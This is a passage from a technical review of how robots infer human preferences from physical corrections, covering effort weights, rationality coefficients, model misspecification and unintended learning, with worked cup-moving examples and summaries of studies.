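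The robot makes the same mistake in reverse when its λ suits most people but not the person correcting it. A weaker person with λ = 15 who also wants the cup moved 20 cm pushes only 5 cm, and a robot that assumes λ = 5 infers that they want 10 cm. The table adds a stronger person with λ = 1 who wants the same 20 cm.

| Person's true λ | Their push (cm) | Robot assumes λ = 0 | Robot assumes λ = 5 | Robot assumes λ = 15 |
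|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 15 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

The formula depends on λ and k only through the ratio λ/k, so a wrong k causes the same kind of error as a wrong λ. With λ = 5, a 10 cm push implies that the person wants a 20 cm change if k is 10, but a 12 cm change if k is 50. The robot cannot tell from one push whether the person mildly wants a large change or strongly wants a small one.

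The person can push again. Suppose the robot moves its path to its estimate of where the person wants it, and the person then corrects the remaining error. When the weaker person corrects a robot that assumes λ = 5, each push closes half the gap, so the path moves to 10 cm, then 15, then 17.5. The person has to keep pushing, whereas someone with λ = 5 would have needed only one push. If the robot assumes λ = 15 when the true value is 5, it moves the path to 40 cm, the person pushes it back by 10, the robot returns it to 0, and the cycle repeats. With any higher assumed λ, the swings grow. Averaging the two estimates, 40 and 0, would give this robot the right answer, but averaging makes the robot that underestimates λ even slower, since its second estimate is 12.5 cm instead of 15.

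### What the robot loses when effort cancels

In this example, if the robot ignores the normaliser and maximises the remaining expression over D, it gets D = d for every value of λ. Skipping the normaliser is therefore the same as assuming that pushing takes no effort. Li and Canberk kept the effect of effort by replacing the normaliser with the value of the best corrections the person could have made under each candidate objective. Finding these corrections requires searching over both when and how hard to push, so they ran the search in advance and stored the results for the robot to look up. In the cup example, their approximation gives exactly the right D.

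The 2017 derivation evaluates the normaliser at the robot's own path instead. A linear reward, which is the form the robot's features take, shows the consequence. If the person gains θ for each unit of displacement, a push of size d is worth θd − λd². The likelihood is then a bell curve in d centred at θ/(2λ), which is the person's average push, so the robot should infer θ = 2λd.

Now give the robot a bell-shaped prior on θ with mean zero and variance α. The logarithm of its belief, leaving out constants, is

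βθd − βθ²/4λ − θ²/2α

The middle term comes from the normaliser. Setting the slope to zero gives the exact estimate:

θ̂ = αβd / (1 + αβ/2λ)

The 2017 approximation drops the middle term, leaving θ̂ = αβd, which is the usual update rule with β written in. This estimate is too large by a factor of 1 + αβ/2λ. It is close to the exact answer only when 2λ is much bigger than αβ, meaning the effort penalty is very large compared with the range of preferences in the robot's prior. The next table uses d = 1, β = 1 and α = 10.

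| λ | Reading without a prior, 2λd | Exact estimate | Approximate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 50 | 100 | 9.09 | 10 |

When pushing is easy, a push of this size is weak evidence of a strong preference, because someone who cared a lot would have pushed much further. The approximate rule does not account for this, so it overstates the weight elevenfold.

An engineer who saw the robot overreact would lower the learning rate, α. With λ = 5, lowering α from 10 to 5 makes the approximate rule match the exact one after a single push. Losey and colleagues tuned α in much the same way when they matched their rule to the fuller solution after the first correction. But α is supposed to describe what the robot believed before anyone touched it, and here it implicitly accounts for effort, which is the role of λ. No single value of α works for everyone, since the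 matching rates for the table's three rows would be 0.91, 5 and 9.09.

The retuned rule matches the exact estimate only for the first update. If the robot counts the same push at ten successive time steps before it replans, the exact estimate rises from 5 to 9.1 and approaches 10, the value that would make this push the average one. The retuned rule goes from 5 to 50. A Kalman filter, which takes smaller steps as its uncertainty falls, would reproduce the exact estimate in this linear case if it had the right λ and β. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (2018) proposed such a filter for corrections and found in simulation that it learned faster than the single-estimate rule, even when the simulated corrections were biased in ways that violated its assumptions.

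### Effort is the unit of preference

Because the probabilities depend only on βθ and βλ, a person with θ = 10, λ = 5 and β = 1 has the same push probabilities as one with θ = 100, λ = 50 and β = 0.1. No number of pushes could distinguish the two descriptions, so there is no fact about whether this person's θ is really 10 or 100. The pushes do reveal the ratio θ/λ, which is how much effort a better path is worth to the person. The robot therefore measures preferences in units of λ.

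Bobu and colleagues fix the unit another way, by requiring the weight vector θ to have length one. The direction of θ then gives the relative importance of the things the person cares about, and β and λ capture the strength of those preferences. Either convention is harmless for one person, but the convention matters with two. If a household robot sets λ = 1 for everyone and adds up their preferences, the stronger person's wishes count for more, because that person pushes further for the same thing.

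If the robot learns every weight from pushes and a wrong λ inflates them all equally, the best path does not change, because it depends only on the ratios between weights. The ratios do change if the designer has set one of the weights in advance. Losey and colleagues fixed the weight on velocity in their simulations and let the robot learn the others, so an inflated weight on height would have made the robot carry the cup lower but take too long a detour. The ratios can also be wrong if effort differs from one direction to another. Suppose a person cares equally about two features, but λ is 3 for pushes that correct the first and 6 for pushes that correct the second. They will push twice as far for the first, and a robot with a single λ will infer that they care about it twice as much.

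### Does effort grow with the square of force?

Movement researchers have measured how effort grows, though mostly in people reaching for targets. In *What makes a reach movement effortful?* (Morel, Ulbrich and Gail, 2017), participants moved a handle against a motor's resistance. In each trial, they tried two movements, chose the less effortful one and had to repeat it, which gave them a reason to choose honestly. The experimenters then adjusted the resistance until the two movements felt equally effortful.

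The experiment compared two identical movements with a single harder one to find how effort grows with force. If effort were proportional to force, two movements at 9 newtons should feel like one at 18. For two participants described in detail, the matching forces were 12 and 14 newtons. A squared cost predicts about 12.7. Across all participants, the best-fitting exponent was 2, with a 95% credible interval for the average from 1.56 to 2.48. This is good evidence for squaring force in the effort penalty at moderate forces. Longer movements also felt harder. A force of 5 newtons in a movement of 1.3 to 2 seconds felt like 9 newtons in one under 0.8 seconds. This also fits the model, which adds up squared force over time. Distance made no detectable difference when duration stayed the same, so it is a poor substitute for force when estimating effort.

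The exponent varies across other experiments. Morel and colleagues review studies in which people squeezed a handle for money or other rewards. Some favoured a quadratic cost, others an S-shaped or hyperbolic one. In another study, by Körding and colleagues, people resisted a force without moving, and the exponent was 1.1. Summerside and Ahmed (2021), in *Using metabolic energy to quantify the subjective value of physical effort*, measured effort from the oxygen that 20 people used and the carbon dioxide they produced while reaching against resistance. The participants then chose between five minutes of easy reaching and a gamble that led to either hard reaching or sitting still. On average they valued energy in proportion to the amount, with an exponent of 1.04. A squared cost fitted the choices of 18 participants worse than an exponent estimated separately for each person.

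The two results would agree if metabolic cost grew as the square of force. But Morel and colleagues concluded that metabolic cost could not easily explain their participants' choices, and *Perceived effort for motor control and decision-making* argues that people are unlikely to be minimising metabolic energy alone, partly because they move faster for larger rewards. The force result is more useful for a robot anyway, because a robot can measure torque but not the breathing from which metabolic cost is estimated.

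How a robot should interpret a push also depends on the exponent in the effort penalty. If the penalty in the cup example is proportional to displacement, λd, the person stops a fixed distance short of the goal, at d = D − λ/k, and does not push at all when D is smaller than λ/k. If that distance is 10 cm, someone who wants to move the cup 20 cm pushes it 10 cm. A robot that assumes squared effort and doubles every push correctly infers 20 cm. But it infers 40 cm when the person wants 30 cm, and 4 cm when the person wants 12 cm. Calibrating the robot on pushes of only one size would hide this error.

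Morel and colleagues also found that people experienced movement as effortful even against no resistance, where the penalty λ‖u_H‖² is zero. With this added effort, the weaker person in the earlier example might give up while the cup was still several centimetres short. The exponential rule also treats a gap of ten units of effort the same whether it separates 10 from 20 or 110 from 120, but the participants grew less sensitive to such gaps as both efforts rose. Their choices followed the difference between the logarithms of the efforts. A model using plain differences predicted nearly as many choices correctly (68.3% against 68.7%) but fitted the probabilities far worse. A robot that relies on that model's probabilities may therefore read too much into small differences between hard pushes.

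Neither experiment gives a value for λ, because λ is the rate at which people trade effort against a better result, and in both experiments they traded effort against effort. Someone would have to measure λ separately, in a task that includes the cup and the laptop.

### Direction, posture, stiffness and strength

Even if the square law held perfectly, one λ would not quite fit every push. Morel and colleagues found that even in simple reaches, inward movements, towards the middle of the body, needed about 1 to 1.5 newtons more resistance than outward ones to feel equally hard. They attributed this to larger muscles and greater strength in that direction. A person sitting beside a robot pulls the cup towards themselves with one set of muscles and pushes it away with another, so unequal values of λ are likely to be common.

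The model also measures effort by the input u_H, the torque at the robot's joints, so the penalty depends partly on the robot's posture. A push of 10 newtons at right angles to the arm, 0.3 metres from a joint, produces a torque of 3 newton-metres. The same push at 0.6 metres produces 6 newton-metres, which makes the squared penalty four times as large. The person's effort would differ only if they had to reach a different distance, which u_H does not record.

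Stiffness has a similar effect when the robot measures displacement. A steady force F moves an arm of stiffness K by d = F/K, so a penalty proportional to F² is proportional to K²d². Doubling the stiffness therefore quadruples λ, from 5 to 20 in the cup example. The same person, who still wants a 20 cm change, now moves the arm 4 cm instead of 10, and a robot still using λ = 5 infers 8 cm. Measuring force gives a smaller error here because the person's force drops by only a fifth. A robot that had learned to convert force into distance at the old stiffness would infer 16 cm. Neither of the two user studies that Losey and colleagues report varied the stiffness.

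A weaker person may have a higher λ, as in the first table, but everyone also has a limit to how far they can push the arm. If someone with λ = 5 cannot move it more than 8 cm, they push 8 cm whether they want it moved 16 cm or 60 cm, and the robot infers 16 cm both times. Menner, Worsnop and Zeilinger (2018), in *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task*, show the same problem with a simulated pendulum whose motor could supply at most 5 newton-metres. When they estimated the controller's costs from periods when the motor was at its limit, without allowing for that limit, they got the wrong costs. When they estimated the limit as well, their estimates were close to the true values.

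Fatigue should raise λ during a session, but the reaching experiments didn't measure by how much. Summerside and Ahmed chose easy movements partly to keep fatigue, pain and discomfort from affecting their measurements, so they didn't test anything like a person correcting a stiff robot arm for the twentieth time.

### Fitting λ to a person, or doing without it

No published study of physical corrections appears to have fitted λ to individual users. Li and Canberk leave λ for the designer to set and, like Bajcsy and colleagues, told participants to minimise physical effort. All three methods they compared included an effort term, so their results do not show how much it helped. Bobu and colleagues also set λ by hand. They use effort to judge whether the robot's features can explain a push, and note that the absolute value of λ does not matter for this if the robot was calibrated on example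 pushes with the same value. Without that calibration, λ can have "profound effects" on the method, and they had no automatic way of choosing it. Even after calibration on a group, the robot could still make the errors in the first table with a person whose effort weight differs from the group's.

Researchers in neighbouring fields have fitted such costs. Menner and colleagues estimated cost functions and movement limits for three people who each held one end of an object while a robot kept repositioning it. The resulting models predicted individual movements with low error. *Modeling and analysis of pHRI with Differential Game Theory* (2023) also used inverse optimal control, to estimate how heavily a person weighed position errors and their own effort while moving a UR5 robot arm. The purpose was to share control of the arm, and the robot already knew the person's target. Losey and colleagues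 describe a 2016 controller that learned such weights during the interaction and became less stiff when the person pushed harder.

Knowing the target makes λ measurable. In the cup example, if the robot knows that D is 20 cm and sees a 5 cm push, it can infer that 2λ/k = 3. A robot could therefore start by asking its new user to correct a few paths towards marked positions. This would give λ/k for the marked positions, but the person may care more or less about those than about their laptop. The robot would also need pushes in several directions and of more than one size, for the reasons above.

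Summerside and Ahmed's results suggest that such a calibration might last. Participants differed a good deal in how they valued effort, but the 12 who returned for a second day chose largely as they had before. The results give less support for calibrating from measured energy use instead of choices. Participants' sensitivity to effort did not correlate with their own energy use, and the group's average energy use predicted each person's choices better than that person's own energy use did.

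Designers who simulate users still pick the effort cost themselves. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) compares three effort costs for simulated arm movements. All three penalise the square of the muscle commands; one also penalises changes in joint torque, and another also penalises joint acceleration. Squared muscle commands would be a better starting point for corrections than squared robot torques because they account for the person's posture, but a robot would need a model of the person's arm to compute them.

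Another approach is to use only the direction of the push, as Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020) do in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*. They point out that a push of the wrong size can make things worse. In the cup example, any push between 0 and 2D improves the task, and that range shrinks as the robot gets closer to what the person wants. Their method assumes only that the push points towards some improvement, and it discards sets of weights inconsistent with that assumption. In a user study with two games and an experiment with a quadrotor drone, it succeeded more often and needed fewer corrections than methods that use the size of the push.

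The model also supports this idea. If effort has a different weight λᵢ in each direction, the best push under a linear reward is θᵢ/2λᵢ in direction i. The resulting improvement is the sum of θᵢ²/2λᵢ, which is positive whatever the effort weights are. Uneven effort weights can therefore shift a push away from the direction of greatest improvement, but they cannot make it worsen the task. The drawback is that this idea ignores how hard the person pushes.

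Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, go further and do not estimate the person's cost function at all. They argue that recovering it can have no unique answer or can depend too heavily on the data. Their algorithm observes the person's actions over repeated rounds and adjusts the machine until it reaches the minimum of the person's cost. It did so consistently in experiments where the researchers had prescribed the cost. But the method needs repeated rounds, which a robot with one chance to move a cup past a laptop does not have.

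The most recent work on corrections, *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026), also leaves out effort. It analyses 876 corrections from 120 people, who paused a robot and supplied a new path, and treats each new path as better than the planned one. For the cup, this reveals little about D, because a 10 cm correction is better than none whenever D is more than 5 cm. If the robot also considers that the person thought the push worth its effort, the minimum rises to d(1/2 + λ/k), or 10 cm when k = 10 and λ = 5. Accounting for effort can therefore tell the robot more about D than the comparison alone, but only if the robot has a fair idea of λ.

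## One push read with the wrong noise level

In the cup example, a robot with the right effort weight λ correctly reads a 10 cm push as a wish for 20 cm. It still has to decide how far to trust that reading, because the person may have slipped or misjudged the distance. The rationality coefficient β sets this level of trust, so a robot with the right λ can still learn badly if its β is wrong.

### How sure one push makes the robot

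Under the Boltzmann model, the person's pushes d follow a bell curve around the best push for their target D, with a variance of 1/(β(k + 2λ)). To get from the push to the target, the robot multiplies d by (k + 2λ)/k, which multiplies the variance by the square of that number. If the robot has a flat prior, meaning no initial opinion about D, the variance of the inferred target is therefore

(k + 2λ)/(βk²)

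With k = 10, λ = 5 and distances in metres, the variance is 0.2/β. The robot's best guess is 20 cm at both β = 20 and β = 80, but the standard deviation is 10 cm at β = 20 and 5 cm at β = 80, so quadrupling β halves the robot's uncertainty.

Once the robot has a prior, β also affects its best guess. Suppose the robot expects its planned path to be roughly right, with a bell-shaped prior centred on D = 0 and a standard deviation of 10 cm. It averages the prior and the push, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. At β = 20 the two get equal weight, and a 10 cm push moves the cup 10 cm. The same push moves it 16 cm at β = 80 and only 4 cm at β = 5.

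If the robot assumes too high a β, one clumsy push can largely determine its estimate. Suppose a person whose true β is 5 wants the cup moved 10 cm. Their best push is 5 cm, but their pushes scatter by about 10 cm, and this one goes 15 cm. A robot that assumes β = 5 moves the cup 6 cm, and its estimate has a standard deviation of about 9 cm. A robot that assumes β = 80 moves the cup 24 cm, with a standard deviation of 4.5 cm, so the correct 10 cm is about three standard deviations from its estimate.

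If the robot assumes too low a β, it learns too little from good corrections. Suppose a careful person with β = 80 wants the cup moved 20 cm and pushes it exactly 10 cm. A robot that assumes β = 5 moves the cup 4 cm. It would need sixteen identical pushes to reach the 16 cm it could have reached after one with the correct β.

One of the two mistakes is worse than the other. The table gives the robot's typical (root-mean-square) error in centimetres when people's targets follow the robot's prior and their pushes follow the model with the true β. A robot that ignored every push would have a typical error of 10 cm.

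| True β | Robot assumes β = 5 | Robot assumes β = 20 | Robot assumes β = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.9 | 11.2 | 16.1 |
| 20 | 8.2 | 7.1 | 8.2 |
| 80 | 8.1 | 5.6 | 4.5 |

When the true β is 20, guessing four times too high is as bad as guessing four times too low. Overestimating is worse when the person is clumsy, meaning the true β is low. A robot that underestimates β ends up between its prior and the correct estimate, so on average it still does better than if it had ignored the push. A robot that overestimates β can do worse than if it had ignored the push, as the first row shows.

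### Overestimating does more harm

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found a similar asymmetry in simulation. Their simulated person moved around a grid of 100 coloured tiles, and the learner had to infer how much reward each of the four colours gave. The person gave demonstrations (walks through the grid), comparisons (choices between two walks) or emergency stops (choices of when to halt a walk). The learner received only five pieces of feedback at a time.

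One version of the learner always used β = 1, a common default. A second estimated β from 20 pieces of feedback about known rewards, and a third was given the true β. These values of β can't be compared with those in the cup example because rewards in the grid have a different scale. When the simulated person was very erratic, the second version lost much less reward than the first and nearly matched the third. When the person was more reliable than β = 1 implies, the first version lost little reward.

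Ghosal and colleagues derive a limit that partly explains this. If a person's choice falls short of the best one by an amount Δ, the likelihood of their true reward is at most exp(−β̂Δ), where β̂ is the value of β the robot assumes. For a shortfall of 1, that limit is 0.37 at β̂ = 1 and about 0.00005 at β̂ = 10, so a robot that assumes a high β̂ can nearly rule out the true reward after one poor choice.

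They also argue that a low β̂ does no harm when the person chooses perfectly, because the true reward then has the highest likelihood whatever β̂ is. This holds in the cup example but not in general. Suppose a perfect chooser slightly prefers A to B and picks A. A reward that makes A far better than B has a higher likelihood than the true reward at every finite β̂ above zero, because it makes that choice more probable.

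The advice to prefer a low estimate of β when its value is uncertain is still reasonable for a robot that only has to act well. It is less safe if the robot needs the actual reward values, because in the same simulations, underestimating β made the estimated rewards less accurate even though the robot's behaviour stayed good.

### Does β differ between kinds of feedback?

Underestimating β can also reduce what a robot learns when it chooses which questions to ask. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person with β = 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for emergency stops and 10 for comparisons. A learner that assumed β = 1 for all three undervalued comparisons, the most reliable feedback available, so it chose its questions badly and learned less.

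Even when β is the same for all kinds of feedback, its value determines which kind is most informative. At high β, demonstrations were the most informative because the person could choose from every possible walk. At low β, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations. An erratic person with many options will often do something that reveals little about their preferences, but in a comparison the robot can choose two options that differ in exactly the way it needs to learn about.

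The researchers then tested seven people aged 21 to 58. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known reward functions. The researchers deliberately made demonstrating hard by having the marker move six times a second and keep sliding in its last direction if the person did not press a key. People had unlimited time for comparisons. The researchers fitted β on four of the reward functions and tested the learner on the fifth.

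Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was clearest when the learner could choose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001). These tests compared 35 trials from only seven people, so the p-values may overstate the certainty. The results support fitting β separately for each kind of feedback, but they do not show that demonstrations are always noisier, because the researchers deliberately made them difficult.

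None of these experiments included physical corrections. A person pushing a moving arm is also under time pressure and dealing with unfamiliar dynamics, so β for pushes may be closer to the value for the difficult demonstrations than to the value for comparisons. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes a correction in the same framework, as a choice among possible changes to a trajectory, so an experimenter could use the same method to fit β to pushes towards known targets.

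### Errors that do not average out

All the slips in the cup example were random, so they cancel out over many pushes, but a systematic bias does not. When the weaker person from earlier (λ = 15) pushes 5 cm, a robot that assumes λ = 5 infers a target of 10 cm instead of 20 cm. After sixteen separate pushes from the same starting path, with β = 20 and a flat prior, the standard deviation of the robot's estimate has fallen from 10 cm to 2.5 cm, so the true target is four standard deviations away. Lowering β delays this false certainty, but enough pushes will still produce it.

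Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied what happens when a learner models bias as noise. They simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, excessive optimism and overconfidence in their control over chance events, using 20 small random decision problems with 64 candidate rewards each. Learners that had the correct model of the bias did well, but those that modeled the same people as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10 did far worse, and sometimes worse than if they had kept their prior.

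In one of their examples, a short-sighted person on a grid walks to a small nearby reward because they do not plan far enough ahead to consider a larger one. A Boltzmann learner assumes the person knew about both and concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as valuable. A person who corrects only what the arm will do in the next half second could mislead a robot in the same way.

In many of the simulations, a learner that knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong still beat the Boltzmann learner. Modelling short-sightedness as a fixed planning horizon when the person actually discounted future rewards, or the reverse, also worked better than assuming noise.

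Biased behaviour can be more informative than perfect behaviour if the robot models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible preferences, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whatever they preferred, so the learner gained almost nothing (0.004 nats of information out of a possible 1.39). A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the learner gained 0.70 nats. Noise can help in a similar way. Someone who always picks the better option never reveals how much better it is, but at β = 1 a Boltzmann chooser picks it 73% of the time if it is better by 1 and 88% if it is better by 2. A robot needs many choices and an accurate β to estimate the difference from these rates. All of this work used simulated demonstrations, not pushes.

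Fitting β can partly compensate for a bias. In one test by Ghosal and colleagues, the simulated person was short-sighted and also paid too much attention to extreme rewards. A learner with the default β lost 37% of the achievable gain over random behaviour, one with a fitted β lost 11%, and one that knew the biases lost 5%. But fitting β did not help with optimism, because the best value varied a lot from one reward to another, so a value fitted on known rewards did not suit new ones.

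Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, take a different approach and model people as consistent. If someone walks to work by a slightly longer route four days in a row, the ordinary Boltzmann model with a known reward still predicts the shorter route on the fifth, because it treats each day's choice as a fresh slip. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential to policies, which are complete ways of behaving:

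P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

where J(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect. Better policies are more likely, but a person who has a slightly bad one keeps it. Each action is therefore evidence about the person's habits, and the model soon predicts the longer route.

There are too many policies to list, so the researchers trained one neural network to produce a varied set of good policies and another to predict a person's next action from their earlier actions. They tested this on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted people's actions no better than random guessing. The new model did almost as well as one trained on a large set of human games, although it could learn a player's habits only from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes.

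This is good evidence that people's errors can be consistent enough to make the Boltzmann model fail. But the players' reward was known, and Laidlaw and Dragan left the problem of inferring an unknown one to future work. The cup example shows why that is harder. Suppose each person habitually pushes too far or not far enough by a fixed amount, which varies between people with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and their pushes also scatter randomly by 5 cm. A robot that allows for both should have an uncertainty of 14 cm about the target after one push, and still 10 cm after sixteen. More pushes will never bring this below 10 cm, because someone who wants the cup moved 20 cm behaves like someone who wants it moved 10 cm and habitually pushes 5 cm too far.

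### When a small error in the model matters

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads the robot to a nearly correct reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that it may not. For any model the robot assumes and any finite set of continuous actions it observes, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose true reward is far from the robot's estimate.

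In this artificial example, the robot sees a push of exactly 10 cm and infers a target of 20 cm. The person behaves just as the model predicts, with one exception. If they want the cup left where it was, they are a billion times as likely as the model predicts to push it almost exactly 10 cm. The range of pushes affected can be so narrow that their overall behaviour hardly changes. Yet the correct inference from this push is that they want the cup left where it was.

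Hong and colleagues rule out such spikes by requiring strong log-concavity. This means that the logarithm of the likelihood, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most

(2/c) × KL

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the assumed model predicts the person's real behaviour. If the model improves, this limit shrinks in proportion.

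The cup example meets the condition, with c equal to one over the variance of the inferred target. The weaker person has λ = 15, the robot assumes λ = 5, and β = 20 for both. The smaller value of c is then 50 and the divergence is about 0.60, so the formula limits the error to about 15 cm. The actual error with many pushes is 10 cm. This bound is useful, but a large error in λ can still do harm.

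Hong and colleagues tested the idea on simulated grids and on a game in which players land a spacecraft. They recorded ten people playing the game and trained a model to imitate them, including their frequent crashes from misjudging gravity. The learner's estimate of the unknown landing site steadily improved as its assumptions about the player moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation. The experiments used demonstrations with one unknown parameter. The theory also assumes that only one reward fits the data best, which may not be true when a robot has to infer several weights from a few pushes.

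### A wrong β with unlimited data

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that with enough data and no limit on the possible rewards, a Boltzmann learner with the wrong β still ranks all policies in the same order as the person does. A learner that assumes twice the true β infers a reward half as large. They also proved that a wrong β is the only error in the behaviour model that always preserves the ranking. If the learner only has to identify the best policies, it can do so for any person whose best action in each situation is also their most likely one.

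This does not contradict the simulations by Ghosal and colleagues in which a wrong β did harm. Skalse and Abate assume that the learner knows the exact probability of every action in every state, whereas Ghosal and colleagues gave their learner five pieces of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues also restricted the rewards to a fixed overall size, so the learner could not compensate for an error in β by rescaling them.

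Fixing the robot's effort weight in advance creates a further problem for corrections. Suppose a push would improve the task by 0.2 but take 0.5 of effort, for a net value of −0.3. At β = 1, the person makes that push 43% of the time and otherwise leaves the arm alone. A robot given this percentage but assuming β = 0.5 infers a net value of −0.6. After adding back the 0.5 of effort, it estimates that the push would make the task worse by 0.1.

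The theorem still holds here, since the person and the robot agree that the push is not worth the effort. But the robot plans with the task reward alone, and its estimate of how the push affects that reward has the wrong sign. Overestimating β can cause the opposite mistake. If the push would lower the task reward by 0.2, the person still pushes 33% of the time, and a robot that assumes β = 2 concludes that the push would raise the reward by 0.15. So a robot that assumes the wrong β may learn the wrong task reward from pushes, even with unlimited data.

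Other errors can be worse. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that two people can behave almost identically but rank policies in nearly opposite ways. For example, someone who very slightly prefers the mug low pushes much like someone who very slightly prefers it high. Skalse and Abate also showed that the slightest error in modelling how heavily the person discounts the future, or how actions change the world, removes any guarantee that the learned reward resembles the true one. For corrections, the second error might be in the rule that turns a push into an intended trajectory.

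These are worst cases over every possible reward function. A robot with a few features considers far fewer, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards could remove some of the bad cases. The restriction helps only if the person's true reward is among those that remain. Skalse and Abate (2024) also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error as the distance between reward parameters, because two rewards can be close by that measure and still rank policies in opposite orders.

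### Preferences and irrationality together

A robot might try to avoid all these assumptions by learning both the person's reward and their biases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a robot cannot determine both from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, the process that turns the reward into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

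In the Boltzmann model, reversing the signs of β, θ and λ leaves every probability unchanged. Someone who keeps pressing the mug down may want it low and choose sensibly, or may want it high, enjoy effort and reliably choose badly. No number of pushes can distinguish these two cases. The model excludes the second by requiring β to be positive, an assumption about people that does not come from the robot's observations.

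Preferring the simpler explanation does not help either. The reversed person takes only a few more symbols to describe than the sensible one. Other explanations are simpler still, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. A realistic account of human biases is much more complicated, so a preference for simplicity would tend to exclude it. The proof assumes the learner already knows the person's complete behaviour, so more data would not change the result.

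Armstrong and Mindermann leave open that the task can be done, but they argue that a learner needs some normative assumptions about which rewards are plausible and what counts as reasonable behaviour. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wanted and whether that person made a mistake. For a robot that learns from pushes, one modest assumption is that people usually push towards what they want. It is harder to say how much more the robot has to assume to distinguish a habit from a preference.

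### Fitting β to a person or a situation

The marked positions that would reveal a person's effort weight also offer a way around this limit, because a known target supplies information that behaviour alone does not. The scatter of the same pushes shows how noisy the person is. If the scatter is 5 cm, β(k + 2λ) is 400, so β = 20 when k = 10 and λ = 5. Marks at several distances would also help to separate effort from habit, because someone saving effort falls further short of more distant targets, while someone with a fixed habit misses by the same amount every time.

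This need not take long, because twenty pushes would typically estimate β to within about a third. In the earlier table, a fourfold error in β raised the typical error only from 7.1 to 8.2 cm when the true β was 20. The larger risk is that people push differently when they pursue their own goals. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on people adopting the reward they are told to pursue, and leave open how to estimate β without assigning a reward.

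A single β per person may also be too crude. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant β with a function of the state, β(s). A robot arm could then give less weight to a push made when the arm is moving fast or is at the edge of the person's reach. Bobu and colleagues estimate β separately for each correction from how much of the person's effort seems wasted.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) let β vary from one feature to another. Their robot first identifies the features that a person's demonstrations taught poorly. It then asks the person to compare two trajectories and tells them which of those features to focus on. When it interprets the answer, it sets β to a positive value for the features it mentioned and to 0 for the rest, as if the person had ignored them. In a user study, these explanations significantly improved the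 robot's estimate of the reward. The robot sets these β values without measuring them, so they depend on the assumption that people focus on the features it mentions.

The experiment used comparisons, but a separate β for each feature would also suit pushes. Someone who presses a cup down may control its height carefully but pay no attention to its tilt. A single β treats both changes as equally deliberate.

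## Pushing the cup down and tilting it by accident

When a person presses a robot arm down to bring a cup closer to the table, the cup often tips as well, even though the person only wanted to change its height. The 2017 update rule changes every weight whose feature differs between the robot's original path and the path after the push. The robot therefore learns to carry the cup lower, but it also learns that tilt is welcome, and when it replans it may tip the cup on a part of the path where nobody is touching the arm. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. The person has to undo it with more pushes, each of which can cause another accidental change.

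### Why the tilt does not average out

A simplified arm with invented dimensions shows where the tilt comes from. The arm has two joints that hinge in the same vertical plane, and the cup is rigidly attached to its end. Measured horizontally, the joints are 0.6 and 0.3 metres from the cup. Both have stiffness K. A straight downward force F produces a torque at each joint of F times that joint's distance, and under impedance control the joint gives way by its torque divided by K. The results are

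drop = F(0.6² + 0.3²)/K  and  tilt = F(0.6 + 0.3)/K

The cup therefore tilts by 2 radians for every metre it drops, so pressing it down 5 cm tilts it by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. F and K cancel from the ratio, so pushing harder or using a softer arm doesn't change it, and the cup always tilts in the same direction.

To keep the cup level, the person would have to twist it back while pressing. On this arm, lowering the cup 5 cm without tilting it takes ten times as much squared torque as pressing straight down. A third joint at the wrist, directly under the cup, would reduce that to 2.5 times.

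The Boltzmann model treats human errors as random variation around the best push. For someone who wants a level cup, the best push includes some twist, and under the model, people apply too little twist about as often as too much. But someone who just presses down leaves the twist out every time. Like the systematic biases in the previous section, this error does not average out, so twenty such pushes make the robot more confident in the wrong conclusion.

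The 2017 approximation causes part of the error. Suppose the reward is linear in drop and tilt, and the robot starts with no prior leaning on either weight. Someone who cared about height and was indifferent to tilt would press straight down, because that takes the least effort. With the exact normaliser, the robot therefore interprets a straight push as indifference to tilt. Under the 2017 rule, which omits this part of the normaliser, it infers that the person likes tilt. But even with the exact model, the robot misinterprets a person who wants to keep the cup level but doesn't manage the necessary twist.

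### Updating one weight at a time

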